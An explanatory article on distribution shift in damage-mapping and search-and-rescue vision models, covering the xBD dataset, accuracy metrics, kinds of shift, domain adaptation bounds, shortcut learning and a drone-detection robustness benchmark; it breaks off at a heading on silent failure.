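# Distribution shift in computer vision for disaster and humanitarian imagery

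## What damage-mapping models do and what distribution shift is

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Disaster mapping almost always involves it, because a model that maps earthquake damage or flooded streets learns from images of past events, and an emergency team then applies it to a new one. The new event may be in another country, involve another hazard, or be photographed with a different camera. Researchers call the past events the source and the new event the target, and accuracy is usually lower on the target.

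The maps matter most in the first hours, when relief organisations decide where to send search teams and how much shelter to prepare. At services such as the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service, experts still draw most of them by eye. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, describe that work as slow, costly and hard to scale when several disasters strike at once. For about a decade, researchers have tried to automate one part of it, building damage assessment, which assigns a damage level to each building in an overhead image. Related models outline floodwater or help drone crews look for missing people. The short paper *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) illustrates distribution shift with a search-and-rescue drone whose visual conditions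 on a mission may not resemble those in the data used to develop its model.

### From image to map

Take a house in Caraballeda, on the Venezuelan coast, after the earthquakes of June 2026. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, describe how Microsoft's AI for Good lab mapped the area with a web platform of that name. Five satellite scenes from three companies covered roughly 210 square kilometres. An existing map already held the house as a building footprint, a polygon that traces its outline, and the software laid these footprints over the new images. A neural network then assigned every pixel a class, and for each footprint the software computed

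damage fraction = pixels predicted damaged ÷ valid pixels inside the outline.

The finished map shows the house in a shade of red, which is darker for a higher fraction. Cloud hid 3,000 of the about 72,000 buildings along that coast, and the platform flagged 8,400 of the rest (12%) as damaged. According to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which relays a Microsoft report, Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used the analysis to find heavily hit areas and decide where to send aid first.

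HASTE is unusual in that an analyst labels part of the new scene and the platform trains a new model on that part. The more common design is to train a model once on past disasters and have it compare images taken before and after the event. Some models, including HASTE's, classify individual pixels, while others crop a patch around each building footprint and classify the whole building.

Errors in aligning the image with building footprints are easy to overlook. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that a satellite image of the Turkish town of İslahiye, taken after the February 2023 earthquakes, was up to 5 metres off the footprints. At half a metre per pixel, that is ten pixels, enough to put part of a neighbour's yard inside the outline of a house. They corrected the image's position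 before scoring any model. HASTE also computes its damage fraction with margins of 10 and 20 metres around each outline, partly to allow for misalignment and partly because rubble spills beyond the building. Interior damage under an intact roof is missing from the map because no step in the process can recover what the camera did not record.

The image can come from a satellite, a crewed aircraft or a drone. The usual measure of detail is ground sample distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. Most of the satellite and drone figures below come from *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025). The delay for aircraft comes from the imagery company Nearmap's description of its own service (2026).

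| Platform | Ground sample distance | Typical coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 30–80 cm | A county | Can take days to redirect; data then go straight to central stores |
| Crewed aircraft | Usually between satellite and drone | Many towns in one mission | About 25 hours from the aircraft's arrival to published images |
| Drone | 2–5 cm | A neighbourhood | Usually flies the day after; crews often carry the files out by hand |

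Drones can fly under cloud that blocks a satellite's camera, though aviation rules may keep them on the ground. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but their images are grainy and geometrically distorted. Analysing the images adds further delay. Texas A&M (2026) reports that its drone tool CLARKE produces a colour-coded building map in minutes, whereas the same assessment used to take 18 to 24 hours.

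### Learning from labelled buildings

A damage network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers. During training it takes in an image of a building and outputs a probability for each damage level. A loss function turns the gap between that output and the human label into a single number, large when the network is confidently wrong. The training program then nudges the adjustable numbers so that the average loss over all *n* labelled buildings goes down:

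average training error = (1/*n*) × sum of loss(prediction for building *i*, label of building *i*).

This procedure relies on the same principle as an opinion poll. If the labelled buildings are a random sample from some population, the average error on a large sample is close to the average error on the population. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) states that training and test data must follow the same distribution. Similarly, the margin of error from a poll of Texans does not apply to people in Nepal. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, observe that most damage models nonetheless assume that data from past disasters and data from the new disaster follow the same distribution.

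*Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (2026) points out that outputs can degrade systematically in a new region or season without any explicit error signal. The network still assigns every building a damage level, and the map looks as finished as it would if the levels were right.

Many of the labelled examples in this field come from one dataset, xBD (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019). It contains satellite images from before and after 19 disasters between 2011 and 2019, including wildfires, hurricanes, tornadoes, floods, earthquakes and tsunamis. Annotators outlined each building on the earlier image, laid the outline over the later one and chose a damage level. The published total is 850,736 building polygons, but the counts per damage level add up to exactly half that, 425,368, so the total probably counts each outline once in each image.

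The levels form the Joint Damage Scale, which Gupta and colleagues built as a single scale for every hazard. NASA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, and staff from California's fire service and Air National Guard advised them.

| Level | What qualifies | Polygons in xBD |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | No trace of water, burning, or harm to structure or roof | 313,033 |
| Minor damage | Partial burning, visible cracks, missing pieces of roof, or water or volcanic flow close by | 36,860 |
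| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof has collapsed, lava is encroaching, or water or mud surrounds the building | 29,904 |
| Destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, wholly or partly under water or mud, or gone | 31,560 |

Another 14,011 polygons have no damage level. The difference between water near a building and water surrounding it is small, and people disagree about labels. Guo and colleagues note that the scale defines flood damage largely by what surrounds the building, so a structurally sound house can count as damaged.

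### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model examines 1,000 buildings, of which a disaster has damaged 50. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| | Truly damaged | Truly intact |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs "damaged" | 40 | 38 |
| Model outputs "intact" | 10 | 912 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of damaged buildings that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are actually damaged, 40 of 78, or 51%. Specificity is the share of intact buildings that the model does not flag, 912 of 950, or 96%. If a rescue coordinator relies on the model, low recall leaves damaged streets unvisited and low precision causes wasted trips.

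Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 95.2%, but labeling every building "intact" would score 95%. On xBD the same strategy scores about 75%, which is why Gupta and colleagues call accuracy a flawed measure by itself.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. It is 0.63 for the damaged class above and 0.97 for the intact class. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight, however rare each class is, and here it is 0.80. Guo and colleagues report that macro F1 on xBD, which has four classes, has levelled off at about 0.80, with recent methods roughly a point apart. That score is measured on the dataset's own collection of disasters, and they caution that such scores are a poor guide to how much performance drops on a new region or hazard.

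A model's overall score can depend heavily on how its scores for each damage class are averaged. The first network Gupta and colleagues trained had F1 scores of 0.66 for no damage, 0.14 for minor, 0.01 for major and 0.47 for destroyed. Their plain average is 0.32. The xView2 challenge, the competition built around xBD, used the harmonic mean instead, which here gives 0.03 because a single near-zero score brings the harmonic mean close to zero.

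### Three kinds of shift

Each training example pairs an image of a building, *x*, with its correct label, *y*. The training data have a distribution of images, *p(x)*, a distribution of labels, *p(y)*, and a rule linking images and labels. A new disaster can change any of these.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, *p(x)*, changes, but the probability of each label for a given image, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Smoke over a burning suburb has a similar effect. A collapsed house seen through thin smoke should still be labelled as collapsed, but its pixels may not resemble anything in the training set.

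Label shift changes the share of each class, *p(y)*, but not what the buildings in each class look like. These shares vary widely. HASTE flagged 12% of the visible buildings on the Venezuelan coast, whereas in Black River, Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, Robinson and colleagues estimated that 62% of the larger assessable buildings were damaged. If the model from the table above is used in a disaster that damaged 400 of 1,000 buildings instead of 50, with recall still at 80% and specificity at 96%, it flags 320 damaged buildings and 24 intact ones. Precision rises from 51% to 93% and macro F1 from 0.80 to 0.89, though the model has not changed. The opposite shift is dangerous because if a team tested its model in a devastated town and then used it on the fringe of a storm, about half the buildings it flagged would be intact.

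*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which uses the same definitions for graph data, calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle. The best answer for a given image stays the same under covariate shift, but under label shift it changes for ambiguous images, because a blurred grey roof is more likely to be damaged where 40% of buildings are damaged than where 5% are.

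Concept shift means that the same appearance should now get a different label. Studies using xBD provide an example. In their experiments, Robinson and colleagues merge minor damage, major damage and destroyed into a single "damaged" class, while Wang and colleagues count only the top two levels as damaged and group minor damage with intact buildings. The 36,860 polygons labeled minor damage, which include houses missing a few pieces of roof, are therefore damaged in one study and undamaged in the other. A model moved from one convention to the other will be wrong about such houses even if the images are the same. An agency that counts only structural harm would create the same problem for a model that learned to treat floodwater as damage.

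Real disasters seldom supply one kind at a time. Wang and colleagues write the images from an event as a mixture,

*P(x)* = π *P*ᵈ(*x*) + (1 − π) *P*ⁿ(*x*),

where π is the proportion of damaged buildings, *P*ᵈ describes what damaged buildings look like and *P*ⁿ what undamaged ones look like. Between two events π usually changes, which they call damage-proportion shift and which is label shift under another name. The two appearance terms can change as well, because a tornado and a lava flow wreck houses differently and the houses were different to begin with. A method that corrects for one change can leave the other in place.

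### What changes from one disaster to the next

The conditions behind these shifts are mostly mundane:

- Region and building style. Roof materials, building size, street layout and density differ from place to place, and so does the look of a building that has failed.
- Hazard. Gupta and colleagues remark that a flood in the United States will look substantially different from an earthquake in Nepal.
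- Season. The İslahiye image of February 2023 includes outskirts under snow.
- Sensor. The five Venezuelan scenes came from Planet, Vantor and BlackSky, whose cameras differ, and a switch from optical images to radar changes the picture altogether.
- Viewing angle. A satellite that looks from the side records walls as well as roofs and displaces tall buildings relative to their footprints. In xBD, changes in the angles of satellite and sun made outlines drift by a fixed number of pixels across whole images, and Gupta and colleagues had to shift the later images to compensate.
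- Ground sample distance. For the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Wang and colleagues used images from the same day at 0.32 metres per pixel for the Eaton fire and 0.57 for the Palisades fire. A house 10 metres wide spans about 31 pixels in the first and 18 in the second. They resampled both to 0.3 metres, which evens out the pixel size but cannot restore missing detail.
- Cloud, smoke and darkness. In the satellite scenes of Black River, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 footprints. Total cover at least leaves an obvious gap; thin haze lets the model go on producing answers from degraded pictures.
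- Days elapsed. Water drains, crews clear rubble and owners put tarpaulins on roofs. After Cyclone Gezani struck Toamasina, Madagascar, Robinson and colleagues mapped the city from an image of 15 February 2026 and parts of it again from one of 29 March. Many buildings went from damaged to undamaged. Repair and clean-up may explain some of that, but so may a change in visibility or plain disagreement between the two models.

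Cioppa and colleagues point out that the image from before the event may be missing or years old, in which case a house built in the meantime looks like a change the disaster caused.

Researchers test some of these conditions far more often than others. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), a review that classified 137 studies by their main test design, found that 48 split their data at random. A random split can put one house in the training set and another from the same street in the test set, so it measures accuracy on data similar to the training data. Thirty-one studies held out a whole event and 25 held out a region (some did more than one of these), but only two held out a sensor.

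## What theory says about accuracy under new conditions

The joint distribution *p(x, y)* gives the probability of meeting a building that looks like *x* and whose correct label is *y*. It factors in two ways:

*p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)*.

The first product describes drawing an image and then a label for it. The second describes drawing a damage level and then a building with that level. Both hold for any set of buildings, but each kind of shift is easier to state with one than with the other.

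| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *p(x)*, the mix of images | *p(y \| x)*, the label each image deserves |
| Label shift | *p(y)*, the share of each damage level | *p(x \| y)*, what each level looks like |
| Concept shift | *p(y \| x)* | Possibly everything visible |

Label shift also changes *p(y | x)*. If blurred roofs like the one mentioned earlier are twice as common among damaged buildings as among intact ones, then by Bayes' rule a building with such a roof has a 57% chance of being damaged in an area where 40% of buildings are damaged, and about a 10% chance in an area where 5% are.

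The earlier example of 1,000 buildings showed precision rising with π, the share of damaged buildings. The general formula is

precision = (recall × π) ÷ (recall × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)).

A detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has a precision of 0.91 (0.32 ÷ 0.35) where 40% of buildings are damaged, but 0.46 (0.04 ÷ 0.0875) where 5% are. Its accuracy rises from 89% to 94%, so a team that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the detector had improved. Damage shares near 40% do occur. Cioppa and colleagues cite a study that sorted buildings into washed away and surviving and counted almost 40% as damaged.

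### Reweighting past events

If only the mix of images changes, a team can estimate the error in a new event from old labels. The method is importance weighting, which counts each labelled source building more heavily if buildings like it are more common in the target:

target error = source average of [*p*ₜ(*x*) ÷ *p*ₛ(*x*)] × error on *x*,

where the subscripts stand for target and source. Suppose that 90% of buildings in past images stood in clear air and 10% under thin smoke, and that a model gets 5% of the clear ones and 30% of the smoky ones wrong. Its source error is 7.5%. If smoke covers half the buildings in the new event, each clear building gets a weight of 0.56 and each smoky one a weight of 5, and the estimate rises to 17.5%. Nobody had to label a building in the new event.

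The method depends on *p(y | x)* staying fixed, an assumption that *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as common to methods of this kind. It also needs every kind of target image to occur in the source. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, include this second condition, called shared support, in their definition of covariate shift. If the new event has snow-covered roofs and the past events had none, *p*ₛ(*x*) is zero, the ratio has no finite value, and there are no labelled snowy roofs to weight. Conditions that are very rare in the source are almost as much of a problem. If one past building in 1,000 was under smoke and half of those in the new event are, each smoky example gets a weight of 500. With 10,000 labelled buildings, the estimate for half of the new event then depends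 on ten of them.

Label shift needs only one ratio per class, *p*ₜ(*y*) ÷ *p*ₛ(*y*), and the unlabelled images can supply it. The detector above flags 80% of damaged buildings and 5% of intact ones, so

π = (share flagged − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05).

If the detector flags 35% of a town, the formula gives an estimate of 40% damaged. But if damage in the new event also looks different and recall drops to 0.50, the detector flags 23% of the same town and the formula gives 24%. The user cannot tell from the calculation that recall has changed.

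### A bound on the error in a new event

A more general result makes no assumption about which factor moves. It comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and in simplified form it is

target error ≤ source error + *d* + λ.

A further term, omitted here, accounts for finite samples. Source error is the model's error on past events. Two models of the type in use may disagree with each other at different rates on source and target images, and the distance *d* is the largest such difference for any pair. Estimating *d* requires images from both events but no labels from the new one. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, the single model for which that sum is smallest.

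The proof compares the model with the best joint classifier, *h*\*. When the model is wrong on a target building, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most *d* higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

λ is large when no single rule suits both events. The two conventions for minor damage described earlier give a concrete case. Minor damage makes up 9% of the labelled buildings in xBD. If one agency counts it as damage and another does not, any model must be wrong about those buildings for one of the two agencies, so λ is at least 0.09 even if both use exactly the same images and *d* is zero. Measuring λ would require labels from the new event, which is what the team lacks.

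This upper bound is often loose. If a flexible network can separate source images from target images perfectly, *d* can reach 1, and the bound then permits any error. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) object in *Accuracy on the Line* that such bounds allow accuracy on new data to vary widely, whereas the accuracies they measured followed a much more regular pattern.

The bound has nonetheless shaped the field, because it suggests reducing *d* by training a network whose internal features look alike for source and target images. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can make target accuracy worse. In its example, each "image" is a single number. Source numbers lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target numbers lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A simple rule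 that assigns class 1 to anything between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere. Adding 1 to the source numbers and subtracting 1 from the target numbers aligns the two sets, so that both fill the interval from 0 to 1 and *d* is zero. But class 1 is now the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target, so at each point any rule is right for one set and wrong for the other. λ has risen from 0 to 1, and a model that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target example.

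Similarly, if intact roofs are bright metal in one country, and another country has dark tile roofs and pale concrete rubble, matching their images by brightness could pair the first country's intact roofs with the second's rubble.

Differing class shares cause errors even without such a reversal. When features align perfectly, a model flags the same share of buildings as damaged in both events. If it is perfect on a source where 5% of buildings are damaged, it flags 5% of the target. If 40% of the target is damaged, it misclassifies at least 35% of the buildings there. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows more generally that with aligned features and no source error, target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the class shares.

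*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the same effect in experiments by Zhao and colleagues with three collections of digit images. Target accuracy rose quickly and then fell as training went on, although source accuracy kept improving. The fall was steeper where class shares differed more. These results are not evidence against alignment where λ stays small and the class shares are similar. But *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which training on the source alone works better than alignment, and without target labels a team cannot easily tell which method will work better.

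### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training minimises average error on past events, so a model can learn any cue that lowers that error. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label describes. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model may classify any animal on grass as a cow if the cows in its training photographs usually stand on grass and the camels on sand.

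An example with invented numbers shows how strongly training can favour a cue that fails in a new disaster. Suppose wildfires destroyed half the houses in the training data. Scorched ground surrounds 95% of the destroyed houses and 5% of the others, so a model that uses only the ground is wrong 5% of the time. A model that uses only the roof is wrong 10% of the time, because small holes are hard to see from orbit. Training to minimise average error therefore favours the ground model. After an earthquake there is no scorched ground, so that model labels every building intact.

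Adding a small share of earthquakes to the training set still leaves the ground as the better cue. If earthquakes supply 5% of the buildings, and half of those are destroyed, the ground cue's average error rises only to 7.25%, compared with 10% for the roof. Earthquakes would have to supply more than 11% of the buildings for the roof cue to have the lower error. More houses from the same fires would not help, since the ground would predict their labels just as well. Real networks combine cues instead of choosing one, but training still pushes them toward the ground cue. This happens early in training because shortcuts are often simpler than the real signal and training tends to pick up the simplest predictive features, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains.

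*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that models that rely on such cues can have high average accuracy and still fail badly on particular subgroups. For example, a damage-mapping model that has learned to judge a house by the houses around it, the shortcut that Guo and colleagues study, might miss collapsed houses on otherwise intact streets.

Having many training examples from a place does not guarantee accuracy there either. *Geographic Bias Analysis and Cross-Domain Generalization in Deep Learning-Based Building Damage Assessment* (Kshirsagar, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) scored leading models from the xView2 challenge at 17 disaster locations. The models did worst in Nepal, which had contributed the most training data. Kshirsagar and colleagues attribute this to the terrain and the buildings, though unreliable labels could produce the same result.

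### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

For years, researchers mostly found that the models that scored best on familiar data also did best on unfamiliar data. If shortcuts alone explained accuracy, the reverse should often be true. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on a shifted test set. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line after they rescaled the axes to stretch the differences near 0% and 100%.

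One of these pairs used satellite images. The models were trained to classify images taken between 2002 and 2013, then tested on images from 2016 to 2018 and scored on the region where each model did worst. Across 162 models, accuracy on the earlier period accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on the later one (R² = 0.984). Changing the network's size, the length of training or the amount of data changed both accuracies, but the model usually stayed on the line relating them.

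This pattern helps in choosing between models, but accuracy still dropped on the new data, since the line lay below the diagonal. Each line also describes many models on just one new dataset. Another dataset would have its own line, and drawing it normally takes labels from that dataset.

Miller and colleagues found an early exception to the pattern that accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on new ones. They tested models on microscope images of tumour tissue from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar images ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the same dataset to train and test a deliberately varied set of models. Over some ranges, higher accuracy on familiar images went with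 lower accuracy at the new hospital. They found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because they sampled too narrow a range of models.

Recent work offers several explanations of when the line holds. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and proved that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed the line. They interpreted this to mean that shortcuts still work on these benchmarks, so a good score is not evidence that a model can do without shortcuts.

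Averaging over a whole test set can also produce the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each unfamiliar test set for images on which the models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the images.

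A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the result needed checking. The researchers picked the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The negative correlation remained, but was weaker, when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost none. The share of test images covered by the inverse pattern varied widely across datasets, and was only about 6% in a dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches.

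Noisy labels can reverse the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Sanyal and colleagues took the satellite collection that Miller and colleagues had used, added an artificial link between region and label, and trained more than 400 models. With clean labels, familiar and unfamiliar accuracy still rose together. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the models until they had memorised them, the correlation turned negative. Stopping before full memorisation restored a weaker positive correlation. That noise rate is extreme, but shortcuts, labelling errors and networks large enough to memorise both are all plausible in damage mapping. In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, adding training data raised familiar accuracy and lowered unfamiliar accuracy.

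How well accuracy on familiar data predicts performance under new conditions also depends on the type of shift. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports that small image classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar data could differ drastically on object classes absent from training. When the classes stayed the same and only noise, brightness or pixelation changed, accuracy on familiar data was the best predictor available, though not a fully reliable one. A high xBD score is therefore better evidence that a model will work on blurrier images than on unfamiliar kinds of destruction.

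### Predicting accuracy without labels

Cioppa and colleagues go further and title one part of their chapter "The impossibility of predicting performance on a new dataset". Their case is empirical and rests on two earlier papers. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani and colleagues argue that many factors besides an algorithm's quality determine which algorithm comes out on top. *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains* (2025) describes a test that leaves out each domain in turn and uses the others to predict how methods will rank on it. In the case studied, prediction was far from a solved problem. The two papers show that prediction is hard, but Cioppa and colleagues offer no proof that it is impossible.

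Garg and colleagues prove that, even with complete knowledge of the source and unlimited unlabelled images from the target, the accuracy of an arbitrary model on the target can be determined only if further assumptions identify *p(y | x)*, the probability of each label given an image, in the target. In one of their examples, the same source data and target images are compatible with two different error rates, depending on which kind of shift took place.

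Suppose the detector from the start of this section relies on one cue, a rough-looking roof. In past events, 20% of buildings were damaged and the detector flagged 20% of all buildings. Of the flagged buildings, 80% were damaged, as were 5% of the rest. In a new town of 10,000 buildings, it flags 3,500. Under covariate shift, the 80% and 5% damage rates stay the same in the new town, whereas under label shift, the recall of 0.80 and the false-alarm rate of 0.05 do.

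| In the new town | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings flagged | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Truly damaged | 3,125 | 4,000 |
| Damaged but missed | 325 | 800 |
| Flagged but intact | 700 | 300 |

The images and the map are the same in both columns, so more unlabelled images would not tell a relief team whether the map had missed 325 damaged buildings or 800. Concept shift could produce other figures, for instance if many roofs in the town were rough before the disaster.

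Practical methods get around this by making assumptions, sometimes unstated. Garg and colleagues' own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. It then takes the share of target images above the same threshold as the predicted accuracy. In their tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they acknowledge that it must fail under some shifts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence can stop tracking accuracy after a shift, and that models can agree more while being consistently wrong. Checking how closely new images resemble the training images is also unreliable. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested 50 models on several sets of radar images. The share of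 images that resembled the training images had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one set, where the correlation was modest (0.30 to 0.36).

Several assumptions would be enough to license a prediction, or at least a guarantee:

- Covariate shift with shared support. Importance weighting then gives the target error.
- Label shift, with classes distinct enough for the unlabelled images to reveal their new shares.
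- A known limit on how much more common any combination of image and label can be in the target than in the source. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, list this among the conditions that can support guarantees without target labels.
- A stable line between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how, where such a line exists, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows a matching one. Agreement needs no labels, so it can stand in for the missing accuracy figures.

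Unlabelled images alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions, but knowledge of the event can make one more believable. Label shift is a reasonable guess if the same hazard hits a similar town and the same satellite photographs it, but a poor one if the hazard is new.

The alternative is to label some buildings in the new event, and Han and colleagues work out how many labels that takes. They want a guarantee for every class at once, which is demanding, but as in opinion polls, halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Rare classes require a larger sample. By the ordinary polling formula, measuring a recall of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 damaged buildings. If 5% of buildings are damaged, a random sample would need about 5,000 buildings to contain that many.

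## Experiments that change one condition at a time

Two real disasters differ in many ways at once, so when a model trained on one does worse on the other, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the light, the buildings or the labels. In a controlled experiment, the researcher scores a model on a set of images, creates a covariate shift by changing one property of those images while keeping the correct answers the same, and scores the model again. Because both runs contain the same people or buildings, the difference between the scores is the effect of the change.

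Researchers usually have to simulate the change because they rarely have real images that differ only in that condition, such as a smoky and a clear photograph of a burning hillside taken at the same moment.

### People in smoke, rain and darkness

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) applies this design to detecting missing people in drone images. The two standard datasets for the task were captured in calm, clear daylight, whereas emergency teams launch searches after floods, during wildfires and at night. HERIDAL contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness, with 337 people in its 101 test images. SARD contains frames of actors playing injured or lost people, filmed by lower-flying drones, with 1,097 people in its 862 test images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three detectors on each dataset, two of them convolutional networks (Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11) and one a transformer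 (RT-DETR). They then degraded the test images in nine ways, each at three severities. Including the clean images, each detector was tested under 28 conditions per dataset, which makes 168 tests in all.

A detector gives each candidate box a confidence score, and the operator sees only the boxes that score above a threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose every threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, because a crew in the middle of a search has no labelled images for retuning it. A threshold that suits clear weather might hide usable detections in bad weather, so they also report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

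For smoke, dust and firelit haze they used a standard model of how air scatters light:

*I = Jt + A*(1 − *t*).

Here *J* is the colour of a pixel in the clear image, *I* its colour in the hazy one, *t* the fraction of the scene's light that reaches the camera and *A* the colour of the haze. If *t* is the same for a person and the ground beside them, subtracting one hazy colour from the other cancels the *A* terms, and the contrast between them is *t* times what it was in the clear image. The heaviest smoke has an average *t* of 0.25, so it removes three-quarters of the contrast.

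For low light, the simulation scales down the light in each pixel, shifts the colours towards blue and adds camera noise, which matters more as the light dims. The most severe level removes 4.47 stops. Each stop halves the light, so about 1/22 of it remains, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe as dim dusk, not darkness.

The table gives recall at the highest severity, as a range over the three detectors.

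| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Standing water | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Muddy water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Firelit haze | 9–40% | 10–41% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

A single average over these rows would be useless to a search team. Recall alone is also incomplete, because glare adds false alarms. On SARD, glare raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 97% to 51%.

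It is hard to change only one condition at a time. Rain and motion blur seem to matter far less in SARD than in HERIDAL, but the simulation sets the length of a blur in proportion to the size of the image. The worst blur is therefore 100 pixels long in HERIDAL and 16 in SARD, although most people are a similar size in pixels in both datasets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani warn against reading the difference as an effect of altitude, since they have not tested blur scaled to the size of a person. Smoke and dust are also hard to compare. At the highest severity they reduce contrast by almost the same amount, yet YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in SARD through smoke and 6% through dust. The simulated dust also differs from the smoke in colour, patchiness and grain, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

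The collapse in low light is easier to interpret. At the most severe level, mAP was at most 0.010 for every detector, so a different threshold would not have helped. Two more training runs of YOLOv11 on SARD also had zero recall. Even a loss of 1.6 stops, which leaves a third of the light, had a large effect on HERIDAL. RT-DETR found nobody, YOLOv11 found 5% of the people, and Faster R-CNN found 45%, so the images at that level still contained enough information to find many of the people the other two detectors missed.

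To check the simulation, Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs. The model found 2 of 759 people. This result fits the simulation, but it is weak evidence about darkness because VisDrone's night scenes show artificially lit cities, and its pedestrians differ from SARD's actors in setting and scale. The study has no daytime images of the same streets to show how much of the loss is due to darkness.

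As a possible remedy, they also trained each SARD detector further on a mixture of clean images and copies darkened to the two milder levels, then tested it on the most severe level, which was not in the training data.

| Detector | Recall at 4.47 stops, before | After | Average change in recall over the 24 other degraded conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 12% | +3.7 points |
| RT-DETR | 0% | 6% | −4.3 points |
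| YOLOv11 | 0% | 19% | −1.9 points |

Some signal therefore remains even at that level, and part of the sharp drop in performance comes from a lack of dark images in training. The best of the three still misses four in five people. On the real night images, YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people before retraining and 4 after.

### Silent failure

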